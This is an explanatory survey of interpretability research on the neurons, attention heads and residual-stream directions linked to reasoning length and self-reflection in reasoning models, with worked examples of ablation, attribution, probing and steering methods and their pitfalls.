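# Neurons and activations that control reasoning length and self-reflection in language models

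## Reasoning models and the parts inside them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The chain of thought runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and produces. Much of it is what researchers call self-reflection, in which the model interrupts its progress to recheck a step, repeat a calculation or start again by another method. OpenAI's o1 and the openly released DeepSeek-R1 made this kind of reasoning familiar. Since 2025, several research groups have looked inside such models for the components that control how long they reason and when they self-reflect. Some report that very few components matter: a couple of hundred neurons, a small percentage of attention heads, or a single direction in the model's internal state.

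The interest is partly practical, because reflection uses computing time. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *ReflCtrl* that it took up 23 per cent of one small model's reasoning tokens on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 36 per cent on the harder MATH-500. Reasoning that stops too soon is also a problem, since Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *ThinkEdit* that unusually short chains go with markedly lower accuracy.

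An invented example shows the form. The question is, "Pencils come in boxes of 12. Mia buys 5 boxes and gives away 17 pencils. How many does she have left?"

> Five boxes of 12 make 60 pencils. She gives away 17, so 60 − 17 = 53.
>
> Wait, let me check that. 60 − 10 = 50, and 50 − 7 = 43. So it is 43, not 53.
>
> *(end-of-thinking token)*
>
> Mia has 43 pencils left.

"Wait" is a reflection marker, a word that tends to open a reflective passage. The end-of-thinking token is a single special token that closes the chain of thought, and reasoning length is the number of tokens in that chain. Starting to reflect and stopping therefore both show up as the choice of a particular token at a particular position. Real traces are often less useful than this one. In a sample that Yan and colleagues print, the model correctly calculates that a farmer earns 18 dollars, writes "Wait, let me double-check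 my steps", gets 18 again, and then sets up equations and gets 18 a third time.

### From base model to reasoning model

A base model is a network pre-trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests paired with good responses, and usually on human preferences. An instruction-tuned model will show brief working if asked. A reasoning model has had training that favours long chains of thought or provides examples of them.

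DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the best-documented case. The company took its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and applied reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earn a reward. For each question the model wrote 16 responses. A response earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, and the training pushed the model towards responses that scored above the average of their group. Nothing in the reward asked for length or for reflection, yet both grew. Counts of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold over the training of this first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. "Wait" itself was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. (The company also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and responses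 jumped in length at that point, so some of the late spike may come from the extra room.)

R1-Zero's text was hard to follow and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added more rounds of training, starting with a few thousand examples in a first-person, conversational style. Human annotators had rewritten reasoning traces in that style, and a language model then rewrote more. R1 and its descendants therefore write "Hmm" and "Wait" partly because DeepSeek chose this style, which matters for anyone who uses those words to detect reflection.

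Most studies of internal components use distilled versions of R1 rather than R1 itself, which has several hundred billion parameters. Distillation here means training by imitation. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned six existing open models on about 800,000 samples, with no reinforcement learning at this stage. About 600,000 of the samples were reasoning traces generated by a partly trained R1 and filtered for correct answers. The six models come from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and have from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reports that they did better than the small models it tried to train directly with reinforcement learning.

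Distilled models are useful for research because both they and their parent models, the ones they were trained from, are public. Each neuron in a distilled model can be compared with the neuron at the same position in its parent, provided the correct parent is used. The parent of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematical training. Papers also compare it with the general Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version, neither of which is its parent.

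Models trained by imitation can also learn the style of reflection before the skill. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, fine-tuned small instruction-tuned models on R1's traces. After 8,000 examples, the share of Qwen responses containing reflection rose from under 5 per cent to about 75 per cent, while accuracy fell. The models repeated "wait", restated their equations and made much the same arithmetic mistakes as before.

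### One token through the network

In the pencil example, after the model has written "= 53." and a line break, the next token could be "Wait", "So" or the end-of-thinking token. The network has to give each a probability.

All the models in question are transformers, stacks of near-identical layers. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 of them, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The model first looks up a vector for the current token, here the line break; in Qwen2.5-7B this is a list of 3,584 numbers. Each layer then adds something to that vector, twice. If $x$ is the vector entering a layer, the layer computes

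$$a = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{norm}(x)), \qquad x' = a + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{norm}(a))$$

and hands $x'$ to the next layer. Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size. The running vector is the residual stream, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress its simplest property: it is just the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Whatever one component adds stays there for later components to use, unless something cancels it.

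The attention term comes from the attention heads, of which this model has 28 per layer and 784 in all. A head compares the current token with every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, takes a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream. Heads work in parallel, and their outputs add up. They are the only components that carry information from one token to another, so any information about the mistaken subtraction in the vector at the line break must have come through them.

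The MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on one token at a time. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write it as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i} m_i(x)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a fixed output vector $v_i$, which training has set and which never changes while the model runs. The activation $m_i(x)$ is a single number that depends on the current token's vector, and it determines how much of $v_i$ goes into the stream. In current models the activation is itself a product of two terms, as Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, set out:

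$$m_i(x) = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(k_i \cdot x)$$

where $g_i$ and $k_i$ are two fixed input vectors and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 18,944 neurons per layer for Qwen2.5-7B, which makes 530,432 in the whole network. Two hundred neurons would be about one in 2,650.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and compares it with a stored vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary of about 152,000. The comparison gives a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

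$$z_w = u_w \cdot \mathrm{norm}(x_{\text{final}}), \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z_{w'}}}$$

A neuron's effect depends heavily on its layer. The output of a last-layer neuron passes through only the final normalisation before it affects the token scores. If we treat that normalisation as division by a constant $s$, the neuron adds $m_i\,(u_w \cdot v_i)/s$ to the score of token $w$. Suppose this comes to 1 for "Wait" and 0 for every other token. The odds of "Wait" then rise by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, so a probability of 10 per cent becomes 23 per cent. No later layer receives the neuron's output, and the attention heads at later tokens cannot reach it, so it can lengthen a chain of thought only by changing which token comes next.

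A neuron in layer 14 adds its vector in the same way, but fourteen more layers then process that vector. The vector can switch other neurons on or off, and attention heads at later tokens can use it. The neuron's direct effect on the score of "Wait" may be negligible while its indirect effect is large, so comparing its output vector with the vocabulary can reveal little about what the neuron does.

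Even last-layer neurons can affect token probabilities indirectly. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found last-layer neurons, in several models of up to 7 billion parameters, whose output vectors hardly favour any token. These neurons make the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation shrinks everything else in it and the probabilities flatten. The top-ranked token usually stays the same but gets a lower probability. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium by disabling three such neurons. Reasoning models are usually run by sampling from the probabilities instead of always taking the top token, so a flatter distribution makes a runner-up like "Wait" more likely to be picked. A neuron could therefore increase the number of "Wait"s without specifically promoting that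 word.

Neurons and attention heads are components of the network with their own weights, whereas a direction is a vector $d$ in the residual stream along which some property varies. The projection $x \cdot d$ of an activation $x$ tends to be high when the property is present. The length direction is usually computed by taking the mean activation over long chains of thought and subtracting the mean over short ones. A direction need not line up with any one neuron, because any number of neurons and heads can write along it. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has more than five neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. Finding one direction that tracks length is therefore a weaker result than finding a few neurons that control it.

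A few neurons could have such a large effect. Geva and colleagues increased the weight of just ten neurons in GPT-2 and cut toxic language in its output by almost half. But most neurons mix several functions, as Avrahamy and colleagues note, so a neuron that responds to reflection may also respond to many other things.

### Measuring length and reflection

Reasoning length is easy to measure. Sun and colleagues count the tokens between the two markers that enclose the chain of thought, excluding the final answer. They cap the chain at 8,192 tokens for GSM8K and 16,384 for hard competition problems, and tell the model to answer immediately when it reaches the cap, so the longest chains are recorded as shorter than they would have been. Base models produce no end-of-thinking token, so comparisons with them have to use the length of the whole response.

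Reflection is harder to measure, and researchers usually search for keywords, but their lists differ. DeepSeek-AI's includes "but" and "however". Yan and colleagues use four expressions, "wait", "let me check", "double-check" and "alternatively". Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models*, look for phrases such as "wait", "let me double check" and "verify". The unit they label also differs. Yan and colleagues label each paragraph-sized step, whereas Zhao and colleagues count a whole response as reflective if it contains a single match, so one "wait" in five thousand tokens counts the same as forty, and a longer response has more chances to qualify.

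Some of the resulting figures are doubtful. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, reflects in 73.8 per cent of its MATH-500 responses, compared with 10.2 per cent for the general Qwen2.5-7B base model. Yet its responses average only 382 tokens, barely more than the other model's 328. A likely explanation is that mathematical solutions routinely include the word "verify", even when the model isn't reflecting.

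The alternative is a judge, a second language model that labels the text. Luo and colleagues combine a judge with keywords. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), the judge labels a step reflective only if it refers to the model's own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises it. Even under this strict rule, reflective steps often made up a third or more of the total. Yan and colleagues checked their keywords against a judge on 28,413 steps. The two agreed on 87.3 per cent, but a method that never detected reflection would have agreed on 82.7 per cent, because the judge marked reflection as starting in only 17.3 per cent of steps. The judge accepted 64.8 per cent of the steps the keywords flagged, and the keywords caught 59 per cent of the steps the judge flagged. Many of the false alarms arose because the judge marked only the first step of each reflective passage. The misses are more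 serious, and include openings such as "Hold on, is that right?" and re-checking with no verbal signal.

Noisy labels affect a direction less than they affect individual neurons, because a direction is averaged over thousands of steps. When Yan and colleagues recomputed their reflection direction from the judge's labels, it had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81 with the keyword version, where 1 would mean identical. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that "wait" alone accounted for about 97 per cent of the reflection its keyword list detected in DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A keyword count is then very nearly a count of "wait", so any neuron that raises the probability of that word will look like a reflection neuron, even if it has nothing to do with checking. Reflection can also continue in other phrasing, and *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*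 (2026) presents cases of this from two distilled Qwen models. That paper also relies on a judge, and it lists the judge's possible biases as a limitation.

### Setting a behaviour or expressing it

Zhao and colleagues hold that a small set of activations in the last few layers largely governs both output length and self-reflection. Sun and colleagues trace short reasoning to about 2 per cent of attention heads, in the middle layers. Both claims can be true, since later layers still have to turn a state formed in the middle layers into a word, but they would describe different kinds of control. Suppose the middle layers detect a possible error in "53", and a handful of last-layer neurons then raise the score of "Wait". Silencing those neurons would reduce the number of "Wait"s, and probably the length of the chain, just as it would if those neurons had detected the error themselves. The question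 for all of this research is whether a small, identifiable set of parts determines reasoning length and reflection, or only helps express what a much larger portion of the network has already determined.

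## How researchers locate the parts that matter

In the pencil example, any neuron or attention head could affect whether "Wait" follows "= 53." Researchers usually narrow the search by ranking all the components on some quantity that is quick to compute, then changing the top-ranked ones to see whether the model behaves differently. A ranking based on observation shows only a correlation, while an intervention can show that a component is necessary for the behaviour or sufficient to produce it. A component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary.

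### Comparing two sets of texts

The simplest ranking uses a contrast. The researcher collects some texts that have the property of interest, such as long chains of thought, and some that lack it, runs the model on both and records the activations. The score of neuron $i$ is the difference between its two averages:

$$\Delta_i = \operatorname{mean}_{P}(m_i) - \operatorname{mean}_{N}(m_i)$$

where $P$ contains the tokens of the texts with the property and $N$ the tokens of the others. The length direction comes from the same subtraction on whole residual-stream vectors, $d = \mu_P - \mu_N$, which researchers call the mean difference. Either way, the result shows that an activation goes with the property in these particular texts, so everything depends on how the two sets differ.

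The responses that researchers compare often differ in several ways at once. Zhao and colleagues had a distilled reasoning model and an instruction-tuned model answer 2,000 mathematics problems. They kept the reasoning model's responses that were correct, reflective and over 1,000 tokens long, and the instruction-tuned model's responses that were incorrect, unreflective and under 1,000 tokens. This left 160 matched pairs, and they selected the neurons whose average activation differed by more than 4. Such a neuron might respond to length, reflection, correctness or simply the reasoning model's prose style. A fixed cut-off also favours neurons with large activations. It would include a neuron that rises from 40 to 45 but exclude one that goes from 0 to 1 only in reflective passages.

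Du, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior*, used a tighter contrast in which only the instruction changes. They gave reasoning models the same 200 arithmetic problems twice, asking once for a detailed reasoning process and once for a concise one, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at the last token of the prompt. The model has not yet written anything, so its answers cannot differ in correctness or style. The difference in activations may still reflect the word "detailed" rather than a setting for length.

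### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. It computes a weighted sum and turns it into a probability:

$$p = S(w \cdot x + b), \qquad S(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

$S$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probe separates labelled examples, for instance the tokens just before "Wait" from all other tokens. The vector $w$ is also a direction, but usually not the mean difference, because it depends on how much activations vary within each group. One standard formula is $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_P - \mu_N)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. The probe therefore gives little weight to a dimension that differs between the groups but also fluctuates for unrelated reasons.

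If a probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, but the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on artificial tasks that did not require a certain property, yet probes could still extract it with high accuracy. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that a classifier can decode a good deal even from random features. Researchers therefore compare a probe with a second one trained on randomly assigned labels, which the second probe can only memorise. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a failed probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

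The direction that best detects a property may also be poor for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a continuous series of directions between the two formulas above and tested each on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests this is because probes rely partly on directions that predict the concept but have little effect on later layers. Confining the probes to directions with large effects made them much better for steering.

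### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labelled examples. It takes the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and decodes it as if no layers remained:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(U\,\mathrm{norm}(x^{(\ell)})\big)$$

where the rows of $U$ are the stored token vectors $u_w$. In the pencil example, a researcher could apply it at the line break after "= 53." and see at which layer "Wait" enters the list of likely tokens. Du and colleagues also decode the difference between their "detailed" and "concise" activations, which removes whatever the two prompts share.

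A high reading for "Wait" shows that the vector already points towards that word, but this is only a correlation, since later layers may cancel what the lens picks up. More often, the lens misses information that is present, because middle layers can hold it in directions that the output layer does not translate into related words. For example, "Wait" may be absent from the readings until layer 20 even though the information that leads to it has been there since layer 12. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how much a plain linear readout misses by comparing its accuracy with the accuracy reached when a small trained network transforms the vector before decoding.

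### Removing and replacing activations

Ablation replaces a component's activation with some fixed value $c$ and recomputes everything that follows. If $F$ is the quantity of interest, such as the probability of "Wait", the effect of neuron $i$ is

$$E_i = F(m_i) - F(c)$$

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some set of texts. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on another text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds a method that sets the activation to whichever constant least harms the model's performance.

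The choice of replacement value can change the result. Suppose a neuron stays near 4 on all text and rises to 5 just before "Wait". Setting it to zero removes a constant contribution that was always present when the later layers' weights were learned. This puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, so reflection may fall only because everything gets worse. Mean ablation removes only the part that varies. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation for this reason. In image-recognition networks, however, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting neurons to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. Zero can be the less disruptive choice for a neuron that is usually at zero and occasionally jumps, because such a neuron hardly ever takes its mean value.

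If the behaviour disappears under ablation, the component was necessary for it on those texts. Testing whether a component is sufficient requires inserting an activation. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two similar texts and copies an activation from one run into the other. For example, "Wait" might be likely after the mistaken "60 − 17 = 53" and unlikely after the correct "60 − 17 = 43". Copying a component's activation from the mistaken run into the correct one tests whether it is sufficient to produce "Wait", and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary.

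*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the two tests can disagree. If a model writes "Wait" only when it has both a sign of an error and a sign that the reasoning is unfinished, removing either sign stops it, but supplying just one does not produce it. When either of two heads is enough, supplying one works, but removing one has no effect because the other serves as a backup. Trained networks do contain such backups. The paper cites a case in which other components compensated for about 70 per cent of a removed component's contribution, so a small effect from a single ablation does not prove that a component is unimportant.

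In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head, which copies "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer, which combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Copying in the neuron's activation is enough to restore "Prize" because that activation already includes the head's effect. In the same way, a last-layer neuron that only relayed a signal from the middle layers would pass the sufficiency test for "Wait".

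### Estimating ablation from gradients

Each ablation needs a new run of the model, so testing every neuron in Qwen2.5-7B at one position would take more than half a million runs. Testing every position separately would take far more runs. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model.

Gradients offer a shortcut. The gradient $\partial F/\partial m_i$ is the rate at which $F$ changes as the neuron's activation changes, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for all neurons at once. If $F$ followed a straight line from the current activation down to zero, the effect of zero ablation would be that slope times the distance:

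$$A_i = m_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial m_i}$$

This approximation is activation times gradient. For mean ablation or patching, the distance becomes $m_i - c$. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (Onami, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses activation times gradient to rank neurons. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to estimate how learned features affect the probability of "wait".

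The estimate can go wrong even for a single neuron. Take one with activation 2 and weight 1.5, whose output passes through a sigmoid to give the probability of "wait":

$$p = S(1.5\,m + b), \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial m} = 1.5\,p(1-p)$$

The bias $b$ stands for everything else in the network that affects the word. The table works the sum for two values of it.

| | $b = -2$ | $b = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
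| Probability with the neuron active | $S(1) = 0.73$ | $S(2) = 0.88$ |
| Probability after zero ablation | $S(-2) = 0.12$ | $S(-1) = 0.27$ |
| True drop | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Slope at activation 2 | 0.295 | 0.157 |
| Attribution (2 × slope) | 0.59 | 0.31 |

Removing the neuron lowers the probability by 0.61 in both cases. Attribution predicts close to that drop when the bias is −2, but only half of it when the bias is −1. In the second case the probability starts at 0.88, where the sigmoid is saturated (it has begun to flatten), so a small change in the neuron has little effect. Removing the neuron entirely moves the probability back down through the steep part of the curve. Ranking by attribution would therefore give one of two equally important neurons half the score of the other.

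In this example, the researcher could avoid the error by scoring the logit, the number that goes into the sigmoid. Ablation and attribution then both give exactly 3. But a neuron that raises every token's logit equally would get a positive score even though it leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) score the correct answer to a multiple-choice question against the wrong ones for a similar reason. The equivalent for reflection would be to score "Wait" against "So" or the end-of-thinking token.

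In a full network, the later layers add nonlinearity too. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to these layers and comparatively little to the component's own nonlinearity. Across 14 model-task pairs, the average error on the five most important components ran from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but twenty-seventh by attribution. Attribution can also overestimate effects. For connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that attribution tended to give about twice the true effect, and that the two correlated only weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$). Kramár and colleagues describe another way attribution can miss a component. When a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make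 the estimated total almost vanish.

Attribution is therefore best used to shortlist components. Kramár and colleagues measure the real effect of each top candidate, which removes components that attribution overrated but does not recover the ones it missed. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use some of their measurements on a sample drawn from all ranks, then use the typical error in that sample to correct the estimates for components they did not measure. On single prompts, this lowered the average error by up to 26 per cent compared with using all the measurements on the top of the list.

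### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along the whole path from zero to the neuron's actual activation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, devised the method for the inputs of a network, and Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used it for neurons inside one:

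$$\mathrm{IG}_i = m_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha m_i)}{\partial m_i}\, d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{m_i}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F\big(\tfrac{k}{n} m_i\big)}{\partial m_i}$$

In practice, the researcher sets the neuron to a series of fractions of its activation, takes the gradient at each and averages the gradients. For the saturated neuron above, four steps give 0.57 and the 20 steps that Dai and colleagues use give 0.60, close to the true 0.61. Sundararajan and colleagues give a more extreme example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, so activation times gradient gives the input no credit, while the integral gives it the full 1.

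For one neuron scaled on its own, the exact integral equals the effect of zero ablation, so it has the same weakness that zero may be an unusual value for the neuron. Calculating twenty gradients per neuron would also take more computation than ablating the neuron once, so large-scale versions move many components along the path together. The scores then add up to the joint effect of the group, and a single neuron's score may differ from the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

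Dai and colleagues tested the method on BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They found about four neurons per fact. Setting these neurons' activations to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. When they instead chose a similar number of neurons with the highest activations, zeroing them cut the probability by only 1.5 per cent. High activation was therefore a poor guide to effect. Rankings based on activation differences may have the same problem, because they also ignore the neuron's effect on the output.

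Scores can also be negative, so a search that keeps only the highest positive scores for "Wait" would miss any neuron that suppresses it. Li and colleagues look for both neurons that promote a behaviour and neurons that suppress it, and test them by silencing one kind while doubling the other.

### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model writes:

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d$$

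The researcher adds the length direction to the model's activations at one or more layers, usually at every new token, and compares the resulting text with normal output. For neurons, the researcher instead multiplies their activations by a factor such as 1.5. If adding the direction makes chains of thought longer, it is sufficient to lengthen them, but the model may still set length by some other means in normal use. To test whether the model needs the direction, the researcher can subtract each activation vector's component along it and see whether differences in length disappear.

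A strong enough push along almost any direction will change the text somehow. When Troitskii and colleagues steered strongly with features that promote "wait", many outputs degenerated into "WaitWait..." and the like. A keyword count would score that as intense reflection, and a token count might well record it as long reasoning. Du and colleagues limit $\alpha$ to a range in which the language holds up. Sadeghi and Becker measure the side effect directly, as the average change in next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences:

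$$K = \operatorname{mean}_{s}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{normal}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when steering changes nothing. The researchers compare directions only at equal $K$, so that no direction scores better just because it disturbs the model more. They note that two directions with the same effect on neutral sentences may still disrupt the model's work on a mathematics problem to different degrees.

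### Random sets and held-out texts

Suppose a researcher ablates 200 neurons and reflection falls by a third. That means little until we know what happens when 200 other neurons go. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build the comparison into their measure of necessity:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}_{\text{random}} - \text{acc}_{\text{located}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{intact}}}$$

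If a model scores 80 per cent intact, 40 per cent with the located set ablated and 72 per cent with a random set ablated, the necessity is (72 − 40)/80, or 0.4. Researchers draw the random set from the remaining components and match the located set's size and mix of component types. If the located neurons are in the last few layers, the random set should come from those layers too. A draw from all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B would take only about one in 28 of its neurons from the last layer, where neurons act most directly on the choice of token.

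Onami and colleagues silenced the top 0.5 per cent of neurons for arithmetic in Qwen3-8B, and its score on GSM8K fell from 80.1 to 0.8 per cent. As a control, they silenced the same number of random neurons, which left the score at 74.9 per cent. But silencing random neurons sometimes had a large effect. On Swiss law exam questions, it raised the same model's score from 14.2 to 43.6 per cent and cut a Llama model's score from 35.0 to 9.8 per cent. Researchers therefore need to test several random sets to see how much the score varies by chance.

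In the same results, silencing the located neurons took Qwen3-8B from 78.8 per cent to zero on PIQA, a test with two options per question. Guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the model had probably stopped producing usable answers. Li and Subramani check for this kind of problem by silencing the neurons located for one task and measuring how much performance drops on others. A similar test for reflection would check whether the model can still write fluently and do arithmetic with the supposed reflection neurons silenced.

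Testing on held-out data helps show whether components were selected by chance. If the scores of Qwen2.5-7B's neurons were just normally distributed noise, the top 200 would still all lie more than 3.3 standard deviations above the average. They would stand out on the texts used to select them but not on new ones. Li and Subramani locate components on 1,000 examples and measure the effect of ablation on 200 others, and Onami and colleagues also keep a separate test set. The test is more informative if the new texts differ in topic and wording, since neurons found on competition algebra may respond to algebra rather than to reasoning length or self-reflection.

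*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the evidence for a mechanism as strong only if copying the activations in restores the behaviour, removing them destroys the behaviour, a simplified version of the mechanism preserves it, and these effects also appear in held-out examples.

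## Late-layer neurons that respond to long reasoning

The claim that a small set of late-layer activations largely governs reasoning length and reflection began when Zhao and colleagues compared 160 pairs of responses to questions from MATH, the collection that MATH-500 comes from. Each pair had a long, reflective, correct response from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and a short, unreflective, wrong one from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers fed both responses, as finished text, to the distilled model, its parent Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general base model Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they kept the neurons whose average activation was more than 4 higher on the long responses than on the short ones.

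Almost none of these neurons were before layer 18 of 28. From layer 18, the number per layer rose in what Zhao and colleagues describe as a nearly straight line, and the last layer held over half of the total. A count rising evenly from zero at layer 18 would put only about 18 per cent of the neurons in layer 28, so the last layer must be far above that line. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the last few layers contribute most to long reasoning. This assumes that the neurons respond to long reasoning and not to something else about the responses, and that a difference of 4 means the same thing in every layer.

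### What else separates the responses

Both responses in a pair answer the same question, so a difference in topic cannot explain the result. But the responses still differ in correctness and prose style as well as in length and reflection. A neuron whose activation rises with position in the text could also pass the threshold, because only the long responses have tokens beyond the thousandth. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* that features found by contrasting reasoning with other text may reflect incidental patterns in the text.

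The preprint contains two accounts of how the researchers chose the questions. In one, they sampled 160 at random. In the other, more detailed account, they started with 2,000 and kept the 160 that gave a suitable pair. If the detailed account is right, the pairs come from the 8 per cent of questions that the distilled model solves at length and the instruction-tuned model quickly gets wrong. The same neurons might stand out less on ordinary problems.

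A researcher could separate length from reflection by sampling many responses to each question from one model. Comparing long and short responses that are all correct and reflective would isolate length, and comparing reflective and unreflective responses of equal length would isolate reflection. But suitable pairs may be scarce. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned small Qwen models on long chains of thought, the reflective responses were substantially longer than the unreflective ones.

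In *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead sampled several responses to each question from a single Qwen3 model and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. Like Zhao and colleagues, they ranked neurons by the raw difference in average activation, but they kept only neurons whose average changed sign between the two groups. The selected neurons again lay mainly in the later layers, so mixing two source models probably doesn't fully explain the pattern.

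Their contrast concerned correctness, though, not length or reflection. Late-layer neurons may matter for all three properties, or selecting neurons by raw activation difference may favor late layers whatever the property. The selection rule made a large difference in one of their comparisons. When they instead chose the same number of neurons by the weights of a linear probe, steering those neurons produced widespread changes in the early layers.

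Late-layer differences can also reverse between tasks. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) finds that chain-of-thought prompting lowered final-layer activation on GSM8K but raised it on tasks with a restricted set of answers, such as multiple-choice algebra and predicting the state of a flipped coin. Zhao and colleagues' pairs all come from mathematics, so the same neurons may not separate long from short reasoning elsewhere.

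### Why a fixed threshold can favour the last layers

If activations are larger in one layer than in another, differences between texts will usually be larger there too. An invented example shows how strongly this can affect a count. Suppose that no neuron has anything to do with reasoning, and that the differences between the two sets of texts are random noise. In every layer they follow a normal distribution centred on zero, but its standard deviation grows gradually with depth. With 18,944 neurons per layer, as in Qwen2.5-7B, the expected counts for five of the layers are:

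| Layer | Standard deviation of differences | Neurons above 4 | Neurons above 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.00 | 1 | 431 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 13 | 431 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 73 | 431 |
| 24 | 1.75 | 211 | 431 |
| 28 | 2.00 | 431 | 431 |

Layer 28 has 59 per cent of the neurons above 4 in these five layers, although it has no more relevant neurons than layer 12. Doubling the spread was enough to raise the layer's count of these neurons above 4 from about 1 to 431.

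Normalising by layer means dividing each neuron's difference by the standard deviation of the differences in its own layer:

$$z_i = \frac{\Delta_i}{s_\ell}$$

In the example, a cut-off of $z = 2$ selects the same number of neurons from every layer. Ranking by $z$ can also reverse the order of two neurons. A difference of 3.5 in layer 12 is below the fixed threshold and a difference of 4.2 in layer 28 is above it, but the first has $z = 3.5$ and the second only $z = 2.1$. If the last layer still held an unusual share of Zhao and colleagues' neurons after this correction, there would be much stronger evidence that these neurons are concentrated late in the model.

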